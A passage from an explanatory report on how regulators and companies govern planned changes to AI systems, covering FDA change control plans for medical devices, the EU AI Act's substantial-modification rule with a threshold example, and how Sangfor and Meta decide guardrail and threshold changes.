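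A manufacturer generally needs a new review to change the plan itself. The guidance is not legally binding, but an approved plan is, and the agency can seize devices whose manufacturers depart from it. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 edition of the guidance explains when a change still requires a new submission.

The law also limits the predicate creep described earlier. When a manufacturer compares a new device with an older one that has a change plan, it must use the older device as it was before any changes under the plan. The limit is partial because the changed version can serve as a comparison once it has been through a later review of its own.

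These plans are spreading beyond AI software and beyond the United States. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed final guidance on change plans for medical devices in general as a priority. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans. In August 2026, FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices and monitor them after release.

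### The European rule on planned changes

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning in use, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

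A threshold that moves between 0.75 and 0.85 by a documented rule should fit this exception. A plan that says only that the threshold "may adapt to traffic" would be much harder to defend, because it does not determine how the system's performance can change. Moving the threshold to 0.90 would fall outside the documented range, but it would require a new assessment only if it also met the rest of the definition of a substantial modification.

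The main difference from the American system is who examines the plan. The FDA reviews a medical device's plan before the manufacturer can use it. For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as screening job applicants, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A provider could therefore approve its own generous range, although regulators can examine the documentation later. Singh points out that Article 72 also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release.

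Like the Act's logging rules, these duties do not yet apply and will not cover most spam filters or chatbot guardrails. For those systems, the company that runs the monitor decides which changes need approval.

### Who decides at companies

Sangfor and Meta have each disclosed part of how they make these decisions. Sangfor has published the numerical conditions that a new version of its guardrail must meet before release. The conditions use F1, which combines misses and false alarms into one score, so customers cannot tell from it which error will be more common.

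Meta's leadership made the January 2025 decision to change its thresholds. The chief executive told users which way the thresholds would move and why, but not by how much.
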